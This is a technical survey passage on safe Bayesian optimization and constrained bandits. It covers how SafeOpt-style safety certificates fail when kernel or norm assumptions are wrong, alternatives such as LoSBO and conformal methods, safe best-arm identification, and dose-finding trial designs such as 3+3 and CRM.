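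In a simulated trial of two drugs, M-SafeOpt's average regret fell steadily over 80 rounds and it took no unsafe actions. A version of SafeOpt with separate reward and safety functions kept sampling poor doses near the safety limit. On the pendulum problem, the two methods did about equally well. In these tests, M-SafeOpt's rates were calculated from the true functions, which a real learner would not have, and the confidence multiplier was fixed at 3 instead of its theoretical value.

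### Many dimensions and continuous settings

SafeOpt and StageOpt search a finite list of actions. With 100 values per setting, two settings give 10,000 combinations and six give a trillion. M-SafeOpt allows continuous settings in theory, but its implementation also searches a grid.

ISE-BO can work directly with continuous settings. Its safety guarantee still applies, because the confidence bounds cover every point and the learner can check any point with a formula, but its convergence theorems cover only finite sets. To choose the next measurement, the learner must also search over x and z together, which is a 12-dimensional problem for six settings. In higher dimensions, Bottero and colleagues therefore follow an earlier method, LineBO, and search along one randomly chosen line in each round.

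Reducing computation does not reduce the amount of data needed. At T = 10,000, the (log T)ᵈ⁺¹ bound on γ for a squared-exponential kernel is about 780 in two dimensions and 5.6 million in six, ignoring constants. The regret bound in six dimensions is therefore uninformative for any run of realistic length.

### Borrowing data from similar tasks

Data from similar tasks can reduce the number of new trials. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026) applies this idea to mobile-phone antennas, where testing one configuration can take a day. To tune a new antenna's tilt, the paper's algorithm, CoSBO, first compares that antenna with others using existing performance estimates for a different setting, such as beam width. It picks the antenna whose performance correlates most strongly with the new one's, takes ten points from that antenna's model of tilt, and adds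 them to the new antenna's models of performance and safety. It then runs SafeOpt as usual.

In simulations, CoSBO needed fewer trials than SafeOpt in the early stages. With the borrowed points, CoSBO can also certify several separate regions as safe at once (three in one run), including some that SafeOpt could not have reached from a single starting point.

Castell Blasco and Bouton say their method, CoSBO, keeps SafeOpt's formal guarantees, but those guarantees assume that every data point is a noisy measurement of the antenna being tuned. Data from another antenna can violate this assumption even when the two are highly correlated. If the other antenna's coverage is 6 units better at every tilt, the correlation is perfect, but a tilt that is 5 units above the safety threshold for that antenna is 1 unit below it for the one being tuned. CoSBO also chooses the other antenna by comparing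 performance rather than safety, and it makes that comparison on a different setting.

A more cautious design would use the borrowed data only to propose targets, as GoOSE's optimiser does, and would certify actions using the antenna's own measurements. This would preserve the guarantee, but the learner could no longer jump to separate safe regions.

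## What happens when the smoothness assumptions are wrong?

SafeOpt's certificates depend on the multiplier β, which depends on the kernel and on B, the bound on the function's RKHS norm. If either is wrong, the safety theorem no longer applies. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, no known implementation of SafeOpt or its variants had used a value of β backed by a proof. Programmers instead set β to a constant, such as 2 in early quadrotor experiments, 3 in GoSafe and 4 in GoSafe's successor.

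The proved bounds are often too wide for the learner to certify anything new as safe, so engineers may want to set β to a small constant. But β includes the norm bound B as a term, so a function with norm 10 needs a β above 10. Engineers also can't find a good constant by trial and error, because β is meant to keep those trials safe.

### How often the bounds fail

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tested how often β = 2 fails, using 100 random functions with norm 10 and giving the learner the correct kernel. For each function, it generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether the whole function lay inside the band μ ± 2σ. The band failed to contain the function for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the largest possible with that average (about 4,450), so the band probably failed almost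 always for some functions and almost never for others. The test was severe, because the measurements were all taken between 0 and 1 while the check covered the function from −2 to 2.

A wrong band doesn't always lead to an unsafe action, so the researchers also ran SafeOpt itself. They again used 100 functions with norm 10, and did 10,000 runs of 20 rounds on each. They gave SafeOpt a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's true maximum slope. The last column of the table shows how far the final choice's reward was above the safety threshold, as a share of the largest margin any action could give.

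| Setting | Runs not started | Runs with a violation, average | Same, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Proved β, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Proved β, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Proved β, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

SafeOpt broke the safety limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst function with β = 2, and in 1,338 with the norm set to a quarter of its true value. Averaged across functions, the failure rate with the underestimated norm was 0.859%, below the 1% that δ = 0.01 allows. But the theorem's 1% limit applies to each function separately, so a low average doesn't show that the limit holds for the one function an engineer is tuning.

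With the correct norm, there were no violations in a million runs, but 30% of runs did not start, presumably because SafeOpt could not certify anything beyond its starting point. With the noise setting in these runs, σ is about 0.1 at the starting point after one measurement. Setting β = 2 would then put the lower bound only 0.2 below the estimate, but a β above 10 puts it at least 1 below. When B was doubled for extra caution, this margin doubled, and more than two-thirds of runs did not start.

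### Why the norm is hard to know

For common kernels, a function's squared norm is an integral over its frequencies that weights high frequencies much more heavily. Under a squared-exponential kernel, a ripple whose wavelength equals the length scale has about 19,000 times the norm of a slow wave of the same height. A ripple a thousandth as high would be too small to notice in noisy data, but it still has about 19 times the norm of the slow wave. If the length scale and the slow wave's height are both 1, this small ripple changes the slope by at most 0.006. An engineer may therefore know how steep a response can be and still have no idea of its norm.

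Measurements can only give a lower bound on the norm, so they don't solve this. If the learner measures the values y exactly, the smallest norm of any function that fits them is √(yᵀK⁻¹y). For two measurements of 1, taken one length scale apart, this minimum is 1.12 under a squared-exponential kernel.

Bounding the norm may have received little attention because kernel regression normally doesn't need a numerical value for it. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently derive a reliable bound from ordinary engineering knowledge.

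### A length scale that is too long

The norm also depends on the kernel, so a bound that is correct for one length scale may be wrong for another. Suppose the true function is a single smooth bump, exp(−x²/2l²). Under a squared-exponential kernel with length scale l, its norm is 1. If the analyst assumes a longer length scale M, its squared norm is

l² / (M√(2l² − M²)).

The norm is 1.06 if M is 20% too long and 1.89 if it is 40% too long. Once M reaches √2·l, about 41% too long, the norm is infinite, so no value of B makes the theorem apply, even though the bump looks smooth. On a finite grid the norm is finite, but it grows without limit as the grid gets finer.

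A long length scale also makes the learner too confident about settings it has not tried. Suppose it measures one setting exactly and considers another 0.3 away. The standard deviation at the second setting is 0.95 with a length scale of 0.2, but only 0.36 with a length scale of 0.8.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tested an error of this size with Matérn kernels, for which every norm stays finite. For the Matérn-3/2 kernel, making the length scale four times too long can multiply a function's norm by up to eight, so a correct bound of 10 may have to become 80. SafeOpt, run with the proved β but the old bound, broke the safety limit in 12.57% of all runs. The paper also reports violations in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function, which can't be right because the worst rate can't be below the average. Both figures are far above the permitted 1%.

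Assuming too short a length scale made the search less effective. Modeling Matérn-3/2 functions with a squared-exponential kernel of the same length scale made little difference to performance, although these functions are generally too rough for the theorem to apply.

### Certifying from slopes alone

LoSBO, the alternative that *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes, removes the Gaussian process from the safety test. It assumes a known Lipschitz constant L and a known limit E on the size of the noise. After measuring y at x, it certifies every x′ for which

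y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h.

The proof is the same as SafeOpt's, with y − E as the lower bound at x. If both assumptions hold, LoSBO never plays an unsafe action, and this guarantee has no failure probability. The Gaussian process only guides the choice among certified actions, so users can change β or the kernel during a run without affecting safety.

In the tests with norm 10, LoSBO had no violations, fewer than 0.02% of its runs failed to start, and its final performance was 90.9%. These conditions favored LoSBO because the noise was never larger than 0.01 and the researchers calculated L from the true functions. With such small noise, a single measurement gives LoSBO a much tighter lower bound than the proved β gives SafeOpt.

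The assumed noise limit E can be a problem when the actual noise exceeds it. Normally distributed noise can exceed any finite E. With E at three standard deviations, about 2.7% of 20-round runs would include a measurement that is too high by more than E. A cautiously large E also restricts the search. The researchers set E to twice the true noise limit so that a noisy reading from a safe setting would not look like a violation and trigger an emergency stop. But LoSBO then can't expand from a setting whose true value exceeds the threshold by less than the true noise limit, however often it measures there.

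There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore everything it safely could. SafeOpt's proof does not carry over, because it relies on using the same model for safety and exploration. The researchers suspect that LoSBO can get stuck in unusual cases, though they never saw this happen.

A variant called LoS-GP-UCB keeps LoSBO's safety guarantee and searches continuous settings without a grid. It did slightly worse than LoSBO in one dimension, but better than SafeOpt with the proved β.

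### Estimating the norm or sampling whole functions

Other researchers keep the norm and estimate an upper bound on it from data, as in *Safe Exploration in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025). Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, note that such estimates are either heuristic or have guarantees that hold only on average over random functions. Like Bayesian intervals, these estimates may fail for one unusual machine.

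Their own method accepts an average guarantee but needs neither a norm nor a Lipschitz constant. The user supplies a way to generate random functions that behave like the unknown one. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws a random function, described by a list of coefficients, and random noise for each past measurement.
2. It makes the smallest change to the coefficients that makes the function agree with the measurements after subtracting the noise.
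3. It repeats this many times and takes the lowest and highest value at each setting as the confidence bounds.

The random functions may include sudden jumps, which no Lipschitz constant allows. For 1,000 settings, the standard formula requires 21,338 functions. A second procedure counts how many of the functions determine the bounds. In one example, it needed only 1,877 functions in total, including 674 in its final set.

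The theorem assumes that the unknown function and the adjusted samples come from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that even if the original distribution is right, the adjusted one generally differs from the one given by Bayes' rule. They leave the effects of a wrong distribution to future work. The guarantee also applies to each round separately. In their experiments, the bounds could fail with probability 0.1 in each round, so the theorem allows an average of two violations in 20 rounds. They had none in a 20-round test on a real pendulum, but one short run gives little information about the true rate.

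### Other kinds of noise

Noise can also break the assumptions, for example when it has heavy tails or depends on the setting being tested. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) have the user supply a noise distribution that a computer can sample. In each round, their algorithm draws simulated noise values and uses the largest as a bound on the real noise. These bounds replace the usual noise term in β. With the paper's parameters and a single function, the algorithm needs 71 draws in the first round and 171 in round 200.

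This works for many kinds of noise, but if the learner measures one setting repeatedly, the noise part of the interval approaches the noise bound instead of averaging out to zero. Tokmak and colleagues don't prove in general that the search ends in finite time. Their safety theorem gives a failure probability of 0.1 for the whole run, but the lemma behind it allows the noise to exceed its bound with that probability in every round, and the printed proof doesn't add up these probabilities across rounds.

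In one test with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the size of the input, the new method stayed safe and the standard one did not. But the standard method assumed a noise level of 0.00001, while the true standard deviation at an input of 0.1 was about 0.022, more than 2,000 times larger. The test therefore mainly shows the effect of badly underestimating the noise. The new method still needs the RKHS norm.

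### What safe trials can confirm

Engineers can study noise safely by repeatedly measuring an action known to be safe. If the noise exceeds E in none of 300 independent measurements, they can be 95% confident that it exceeds E less than 1% of the time for that action. LoSBO requires a strict limit on the noise, which this test does not establish, and the noise may be larger for other actions.

Safe trials can't confirm a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the function is 1.0 at one safe setting and 0.8 at another half a unit away. This rules out a Lipschitz constant below 0.4, but the function could fall ten times as fast just beyond the second setting. Estimating the constant from a wider range of settings would require trials whose safety depends on already knowing it.

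Likewise, safe measurements may reveal that an assumed length scale, norm or distribution of random functions is wrong, but they cannot show that it remains correct in the untested region, so support for it there has to come from elsewhere. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physics or a detailed simulation. This gives LoSBO a practical advantage, because L is a maximum rate of change, which engineers can interpret. The user must still judge whether the simulation is accurate where the real machine might fail.

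### Limiting the rate of violations

Conformal methods avoid assumptions about the safety function by accepting some violations. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) let the user choose a maximum violation rate ν. After each trial, the learner sees whether the action was safe and adjusts β.

Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, set out the rule. The learner keeps a score D, which it raises by η(1 − a) after a violation and lowers by ηa after a safe trial, where η is a step size and a is a target slightly stricter than ν. It sets β so that a normal variable lies within β standard deviations of its mean with probability D. If D is 0.95, for example, β is 1.96. If D is zero or less, β is zero and the learner treats its best estimate as exact.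 If D reaches 1, β is infinite and the learner can choose only actions already known to be safe.

Suppose a run has 100 rounds, ν is 0.1, η is 0.2 and D starts at zero. The formula gives a ≈ 0.04. After n violations in 99 rounds, D is 0.2(n − 4). A violation can happen only while D is below 1 and raises it by less than 0.2, so D stays below 1.2 and n is below 10. The last round can add at most one more violation, so the total never exceeds ten. This argument does not use the kernel, so it holds even if the Gaussian process is useless.

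The learner needs a safe action to fall back on and must be able to recognise violations. When safety measurements are noisy, Zhang and colleagues guarantee only that the violation rate stays below its limit with a chosen probability, and this guarantee requires a known bound on the tails of the noise.

The conformal guarantee allows violations in every run. With ν = 0.1, each run of 100 rounds may contain ten violations of any severity. SafeOpt with δ = 0.1 keeps at least 90% of runs free of violations if its assumptions hold. The conformal guarantee may therefore be acceptable when a violation does little harm, such as slowing a web page, but not when it could crash a helicopter.

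### Comparing with an outcome nobody saw

Avery and colleagues apply this approach when safety means not doing much worse than a standard treatment. A doctor who gives a patient the new treatment never sees how that patient would have done on the old one, so the learner has to estimate it.

The researchers train a predictor on some data from earlier patients who received standard care, then measure its errors on the rest. Suppose the predicted fall in blood pressure under standard care is 12 units, and the allowance for error is 6. Standard care would then probably have lowered blood pressure by at most 18 units. If the new treatment lowers it by 15 and the permitted shortfall is 5, the learner counts the trial as safe, because 15 is above 18 − 5 = 13.

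If this upper limit is wrong for at most a share ε of patients, the learner must aim for a stricter violation rate of (ν − ε)/(1 − ε). With ν = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the target is about 0.04. With four such estimates, each allowed to fail 1% of the time, the target falls to about 0.01. A finite 99% limit also requires error data from at least 99 earlier patients.

The errors in these estimates are random, unlike the count of observed violations, so some runs can exceed the target rate by chance even when the method is correct on average. In experiments with film recommendations and a simulated chemical reaction, the violation rate stayed below the target of 0.1. The method returned to the standard action more often when the permitted shortfall was small. Avery and colleagues use a blood-pressure trial as their motivating example, but they warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough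 for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

### Functions that drift

All the certificates above that rest on old measurements assume the function stays the same. But machines wear out, and a setting that was safe last month may no longer be safe. LoSBO and the original version of SafeOpt never remove an action from the certified set, so neither can respond to such a change.

If the function at any setting can change by at most ρ per round, we can give LoSBO's certificates an expiry date. A measurement y from s rounds ago certifies x′ only while

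y − E − L|x − x′| − ρs ≥ h.

Suppose y − E was 0.3 above the threshold, L is 1 and ρ is 0.01. The certificate then lasts 30 rounds at the measured setting and 20 rounds at a setting 0.1 away. The learner has to measure again before its certificates expire, or it will have no certified action left. Like L, ρ has to come from outside knowledge, because slow drift so far does not rule out a sudden fault.

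The online conformal rule tolerates drift in the function because its proof relies only on the number of violations. But its fallback action must stay safe, and the learner may discover each change by violating the constraint.

Estimates of an unseen outcome are more fragile because they depend on earlier patients resembling current ones. If a trial moves to a hospital with older patients, Avery and colleagues pause the trial, observe the new patients and give more weight to earlier patients who resemble them. If the patient population changes gradually, they give old data less weight and use the standard treatment every other round to collect new data, which halves how often they try new treatments.

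In simulations, the violation rate stayed below the target when the weights were correct. When the learner did not account for an early sudden change, its estimates were no longer guaranteed to be accurate. The method also has to detect the change and identify its type. It handles changes in who the patients are, but not in how similar patients respond to standard care. Nobody can calculate before the trial how much wrong weights will reduce accuracy.

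## How can the best safe option be identified in few tests?

Most of the learners so far lose reward whenever they try a poor action. A laboratory that screens drugs is in a different position. It runs some tests, stops and recommends one drug, so only the recommendation has to be good. This is pure exploration, or best-arm identification if the aim is to find a single best arm. Adding safety gives three different tasks:

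- Recommend a safe option after tests that may themselves be unsafe, as in a test tube or a simulator.
- Recommend a safe option after tests that all had to be safe, as when each test is a patient.
- Learn a whole function, or the boundary of its safe region, from safe tests alone.

In the fixed-confidence setting, the learner decides when to stop, and its recommendation must be correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of tests it needs is its sample complexity. In the fixed-budget setting, the number of tests is set in advance, and the goal is to minimize the probability of a wrong recommendation.

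### What a small margin costs

Suppose each test of an option gives a harm score between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent scores falls more than m below the true mean with probability at most exp(−2nm²). For this to be 5%, n must be

ln(20) / (2m²).

That is about 150 tests for a margin of 0.1 and about 600 for a margin of 0.05. With a fixed budget of 150 tests and a margin of 0.05, the bound on the error probability is 47%.

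Even these numbers are too low. If the true mean is exactly 0.1 below the limit, 150 tests will certify the option only about half the time, because the measured average is about as likely to land above the true mean as below it. Certifying it at least 95% of the time requires an interval half as wide, which takes 600 tests. To keep the chance of any error among ten options at 5%, each option needs 265 tests instead of 150.

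Hoeffding's inequality is loose when harm is rare. If each test either causes harm or doesn't, 29 tests without harm are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below 10%.

### When the tests may be unsafe

A learner can save tests by rejecting an option for being unsafe or for being worse than a safe one, whichever is easier to show. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) studies this choice when the learner can test a drug's potency and each of its safety properties separately, as laboratories often do.

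Take three drugs and a toxicity limit of 0.5. The difficulty of each comparison is one divided by the square of the gap.

| Drug | Potency | Toxicity | Easiest thing to show | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | It is safe | 25 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.90 | It is unsafe | 6.25 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.52 | It is weaker than A | 6.25 |

Cai and Kandasamy prove that with unit-variance Gaussian noise, any learner needs on average at least 2H·ln(1/(2.4δ)) tests, where H is the total difficulty. Here H is 37.5, so with δ = 0.05 the bound is about 160 tests. A laboratory that first determined whether each drug was safe would need at least 10,600 tests for drug C alone.

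Their algorithm has no advance information about which reason will be easier. It repeatedly picks one or two promising drugs, tests the potency of each, and tests one safety property of any it has not yet found safe. As δ approaches zero, its sample complexity matches the lower bound.

Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, study the case where options share features, so testing one gives information about others. Their algorithm, BESIDE, works in rounds, with a smaller tolerance each round. In each round, it runs one set of tests to estimate safety and another to estimate differences in reward.

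An example from the paper shows why BESIDE needs tests of both reward and cost. Each option has two features, its reward and its cost. The options are (0.25, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.5 + a), where a is small, and the cost limit is halfway between their costs. The higher-reward option is unsafe, so the learner can reject it only by measuring its cost. But the options differ mainly in reward, so tests designed to compare their rewards focus on that feature. With tolerance ε, a learner that uses only such tests needs on the order of 1/ε³ of them, while BESIDE needs about 1/ε². At ε = 0.1, that is a tenfold difference, ignoring constants.

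In simulations with up to 100 arms, BESIDE needed as few as half the tests used by a method that first determined which arms were safe. Camilleri and colleagues also adapted the idea to choose which examples to label when training a classifier with a limit on false discoveries. On income and credit data sets, the adapted method needed about half as many labels as random selection.

BESIDE may recommend an option that exceeds the safety limit by up to ε, unless the user gives the learner a limit that is ε lower, as with DOSLB. It does not restrict which options it tests, so it may test unsafe ones. Camilleri and colleagues leave safety during exploration as an open problem.

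### When the answer is a mixture

In *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints*, Das and Basu (2026) look for the best mixture of arms under linear limits that the learner has to estimate. In one experiment, a mixture of 12 films may give at most 30% of its weight to action films and must give at least 30% to family and drama films.

Suppose first that the learner knows the limits. It then has to rule out every set of mean rewards λ under which a different permitted mixture would be best. If a share ωₐ of the tests goes to arm a, and the noise is Gaussian with unit variance, each test provides on average

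Σₐ ωₐ(μₐ − λₐ)²/2

of evidence against λ, where μₐ is now the true mean reward. The best allocation makes this sum as large as possible for the λ that is hardest to rule out. If the sum is then E, any learner needs on average at least ln(1/2.4δ)/E tests.

The limits determine which mixtures the learner must compare. Suppose three arms have mean rewards of 0.9, 0.88 and 0.3. Without limits, the learner must separate the first two, which takes at least 42,000 tests with δ = 0.05. If a known limit forbids the second arm, the lower bound falls to about 47. If the means are instead 0.9, 0.32 and 0.3, a limit that forbids the first arm raises the lower bound, because the learner must then separate the other two. *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2023) analyses both effects for known limits in general.

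When the limits are unknown, a small error in estimating them can change which mixture of arms appears best. In a three-arm example, Das and Basu change a limit by 0.005, which changes the best mixture and raises the sample complexity to tens of thousands. They therefore accept any permitted mixture whose reward is within a tolerance r of the best.

Their learner keeps every mixture that could plausibly meet the limits. To allocate its tests, it subtracts a penalty from the evidence,

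Σᵢ ℓᵢ·(Ãω)ᵢ,

where Ã is an optimistic estimate of the limits, scaled so that a positive value of (Ãω)ᵢ is a violation of limit i, and ℓᵢ ≥ 0 is a price called a Lagrange multiplier. The limits therefore affect the tests as well as the answer, because an allocation that seems to break a limit looks less attractive.

This discourages unsafe tests but doesn't prevent them. The learner starts by playing every arm once, and later it allows allocations that might be safe. Das and Basu's bound on total violation grows in proportion to the number of tests. With their scaling, no allocation can violate a limit by more than 1 per test, so the bound doesn't show that violations become rarer. In their experiments, one of their two algorithms, LAGEX, generally had the fewest violations. As with OPLB, a permitted mixture can include an arm that would break a limit on its own.

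Not knowing the limits multiplies the other algorithm's bound on sample complexity by 1 + s as δ approaches zero. Here s is the largest slack that the best mixture leaves under any limit, divided by the smallest. The bound for LAGEX avoids this factor as δ approaches zero, but it includes an extra 2s tests when δ is fixed. If the best mixture exactly meets one of the limits, the smallest slack is zero and s is infinite, so neither bound is useful. This will often happen, because the best solution of a linear programme usually lies on a limit. In the film experiment, LAGEX needed the fewest tests of the methods that had to estimate the limits, while the other algorithm, LATS, did no better than testing all films equally often.

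### When every test must be safe

*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) requires every test to be safe and lets the learner adjust each drug's dose. Drug i at dose a has a mean effect of aθᵢ and a mean toxicity of aμᵢ, which must not exceed τ. The learner knows one safe starting dose for each drug. The learner must find the drug with the greatest effect at its largest safe dose, τ/μᵢ.

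Their algorithm, SafeBAI-Linear, starts with a tolerance ε of 1/2 and halves it in each further stage. If a is the largest dose of a drug that it has certified so far, it does the following:

1. It tests each remaining drug at that dose often enough to know the mean effect and mean toxicity there to within ε. This gives estimates θ̂ and μ̂, each accurate to within ε/a.
2. It raises the certified dose to τ/(μ̂ + ε/a).
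3. It computes τ/(μ̂ − ε/a), a dose that is at least as high as the true limit. (If the bracket isn't positive, there is no such bound yet.)
4. It uses these two doses to bound the drug's greatest safe effect from below and above, and drops any drug whose upper bound is below another drug's lower bound.

The new dose is safe because μ̂ + ε/a is at least μᵢ whenever the estimates are accurate to within ε/a.

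Wang and colleagues' simulation includes a drug with θ = 1 and μ = 1 and another with θ = 0.9 and μ = 1.5. With τ = 1, the drugs' largest safe doses are 1 and 0.67, and their greatest safe effects are 1 and 0.6. The table shows a run with only these two drugs, starting doses of 0.1, unit-variance noise and δ = 0.05, assuming for simplicity that the estimates are exact.

| Stage | Tests of each drug | Dose of first drug | Dose of second drug |
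|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 229 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1,020 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 4,373 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

After stage 4, the second drug's effect is at most 0.74 and the first drug's is at least 0.85, so the learner can stop. It never had to find the second drug's exact limit, but it used more than 11,000 tests.

Write qᵢ for θᵢ/μᵢ, q⋆ for the same ratio for the best drug, and Δᵢ for the difference between the two drugs' greatest safe effects. If no drug has a maximum dose below its safety limit, the sample complexity is, up to constants and logarithms,

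log(d/δ)·Σᵢ (1 + q⋆² + qᵢ²)/Δᵢ²

for d drugs, plus a term for raising the doses that doesn't depend on the gaps Δᵢ. The terms in q come from having to locate the safety limits. Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same sum, which applies even to a learner that may use any safe dose from the start. When the gaps are small enough, keeping every test safe therefore adds little to the order of the sample complexity.

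In a trial of realistic size, the additional term may add many tests. It contains 1/τ⁸, which is 100 million if τ is 0.1, while the lower bound in the example is only about 21 tests.

The linear model assumes that doubling the dose doubles both effect and toxicity. Wang and colleagues' second algorithm assumes only that both rise with the dose and that toxicity rises by at most 1 per unit. The learner can then raise the dose safely by a Lipschitz rule like SafeOpt's. But it can't always reject a drug using safe tests alone, because the drug's effect might jump just below the largest safe dose. The algorithm may therefore exceed the toxicity limit by a small amount chosen by the user. The drug's effect at a dose just over the limit is an upper bound on its effect at every safe dose.

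In a simulated drug trial, this second algorithm needed about half as many tests as SafeOpt, which has no stopping rule of its own and was run with a borrowed one. The simulation is an odd model of a trial because a dose of zero has a toxicity of 0.5, above the limit of 0.3, so every safe dose is negative. Negative doses make sense only on a shifted scale, such as the logarithm of the amount.

This method needs separate tests for each drug, because results for one are not evidence about another. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) combines safe testing with features shared across options. Its learner first tests every option at a reduced level known to be safe, then concentrates on the comparisons that are hardest to settle. The first phase adds a separate term to the sample complexity, much as random exploration adds regret in Safe-LUCB.

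### Learning the whole function

An engineer building a model of an engine needs accurate predictions across its operating range, including settings that perform badly. Safe active learning with Gaussian processes, which Schreiter and colleagues introduced in 2015, addresses this task. In the version described in *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2024), one Gaussian process models the function, and another models a safety signal z that is safe when it is at least zero. In each step, the learner measures the setting with the highest posterior variance among those for which

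P(z ≥ 0) = Φ(m/s) ≥ α.

Here m and s are the predicted mean and standard deviation of z, and Φ is the normal distribution function. The paper's experiments use α = 0.977, which requires m to be at least 2s. If m is 0.5, a setting with s = 0.2 has a probability of 0.994 and passes, while one with s = 0.3 has a probability of 0.952 and fails.

SafeOpt would skip an uncertain setting that could neither be the best nor enlarge the certified set, but this learner measures it because the model has to be accurate there too. If the kernel is fixed, the posterior variance doesn't depend on the measured values, so those values affect the order of the tests only by changing which settings meet the safety condition.

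Like SEGE's risk levels, α applies to a single test, so 100 tests that only just passed the safety check would include about 2.3 unsafe ones on average. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning* also warns that the calculated probability is for a setting drawn at random, whereas the learner picks settings where its model is uncertain. Refitting the kernel during the run is usual and works better in the authors' experience, but SafeOpt's proof assumes a fixed kernel.

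Later versions extend the method to systems that change over time. *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (2024) covers dynamic exploration, where the whole path between settings must be safe. Checking a path takes more computation than checking a point, and *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (2024) speeds up the check so the learner can take more measurements in the same time. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) counts violations and measures how often nominal 95% intervals contain the true value. The second measure can reveal an overconfident model before it causes a violation, but only where the learner has data.

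Learning the whole model wastes tests if the model is needed only for good control. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network and rewards exploration only up to a set threshold. Once the controller has enough information for nearly optimal control, it stops exploring and optimizes only its main objective.

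## Can dose-finding trials be run as constrained bandits?

A dose-finding trial must end with a good recommendation, and every test along the way is done on a patient. Phase I, the first stage of testing a drug in people, looks for the dose to use in later trials. The arms are a few doses, usually between three and ten, that doctors choose in advance. The cost is 1 if the patient has a serious side effect, called a dose-limiting toxicity, and 0 otherwise, so a dose's expected cost is the probability that it causes one. Phase I/II trials also measure whether the drug works, and this efficacy is the reward.

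*On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* (Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere, 2019) defines the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) as the dose whose toxicity is closest to a target, typically between 0.2 and 0.35. The definition comes from chemotherapy, where doctors assume that stronger doses work better and want the strongest one patients can tolerate. Unlike the cost limits in earlier sections, the target is not an upper bound, so the MTD's toxicity can exceed it. If the target is 0.30 and two doses have toxicities of 0.25 and 0.33, the MTD is the second dose because 0.33 is closer to 0.30.

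UCB doesn't carry over directly to dose-finding. It picks the arm with the highest plausible value, but the confidence intervals of several doses may all contain the target toxicity rate, which leaves no basis for ranking them.

### The 3+3 design and the continual reassessment method

The best-known procedure is the 3+3 design:

1. Doctors give the lowest dose to three patients.
2. If nobody has a toxic reaction, they move up to the next dose and repeat.
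3. If one patient reacts, they give the same dose to three more, and move up if none of those reacts.
4. Otherwise they stop and recommend the previous dose, or no dose if they were still at the lowest.

*Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies* (O'Quigley and Zohar, 2006) calls this design "memoryless" because each decision ignores what happened at other doses. It also makes many mistakes. A dose with a toxicity of 0.45 passes 23% of the time, and one with a toxicity of 0.10 fails 9% of the time. If the first five doses all have a toxicity of 0.10, the trial has a 39% chance of stopping before it gets past them. The design is a rule for moving up and stopping, with no reward to maximise or regret to bound.

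The continual reassessment method, or CRM, uses all the data. Before the trial, physicians guess the toxicity of each dose, and a statistician fits a curve with one or two adjustable parameters to the guesses. After each group of patients, the CRM updates the curve by Bayes' rule and gives the next group the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target. At the end, it recommends the dose it would have given next.

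Suppose the initial toxicity guesses for six doses are 0.06, 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, and the model raises all of them to the same unknown power a. This example ignores the prior on a. If three of six patients have toxic reactions to the third dose, a is about 0.43, and the estimate for the first dose rises from 0.06 to 0.30. With a target of 0.30, the CRM goes down two levels. If only one of ten patients had reacted, a would be about 1.43, and the fifth dose would have an estimated toxicity of 0.27. The CRM would then jump to the fifth dose before anyone had tried the fourth, so trial protocols often forbid skipping doses.

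Aziz and colleagues describe the CRM as a greedy strategy that always plays the arm that looks best and never explores on purpose. Theorists have found conditions under which its recommendation converges to the MTD, but Aziz and colleagues know of no finite-time bound on its errors.

### Thompson sampling with 36 patients

Thompson sampling adapts easily to dose-finding because it requires only a definition of the best arm. Aziz and colleagues sample a toxicity curve from the posterior and give the dose that would be the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) if that curve were correct.

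Their theorem covers the simplest version, which treats the doses as unrelated. It shows that the number of patients given any particular wrong dose grows only logarithmically with the size of the trial. But in a trial of 36 patients, with a target toxicity of 0.30 and a maximum tolerated dose exactly on target, the leading term for a dose with a toxicity of 0.15 is about 59 patients, more than the trial enrolls.

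The versions of Thompson sampling meant for practical use assume that toxicity rises with dose, and two of them also limit exploration. TS(ε) rejects a sampled dose if its estimated toxicity differs by more than ε from that of the dose chosen by the continual reassessment method (CRM). TS_A considers only doses already tried and the next one up, and excludes any dose that is more than 80% likely to be more toxic than the maximum tolerated dose (MTD).

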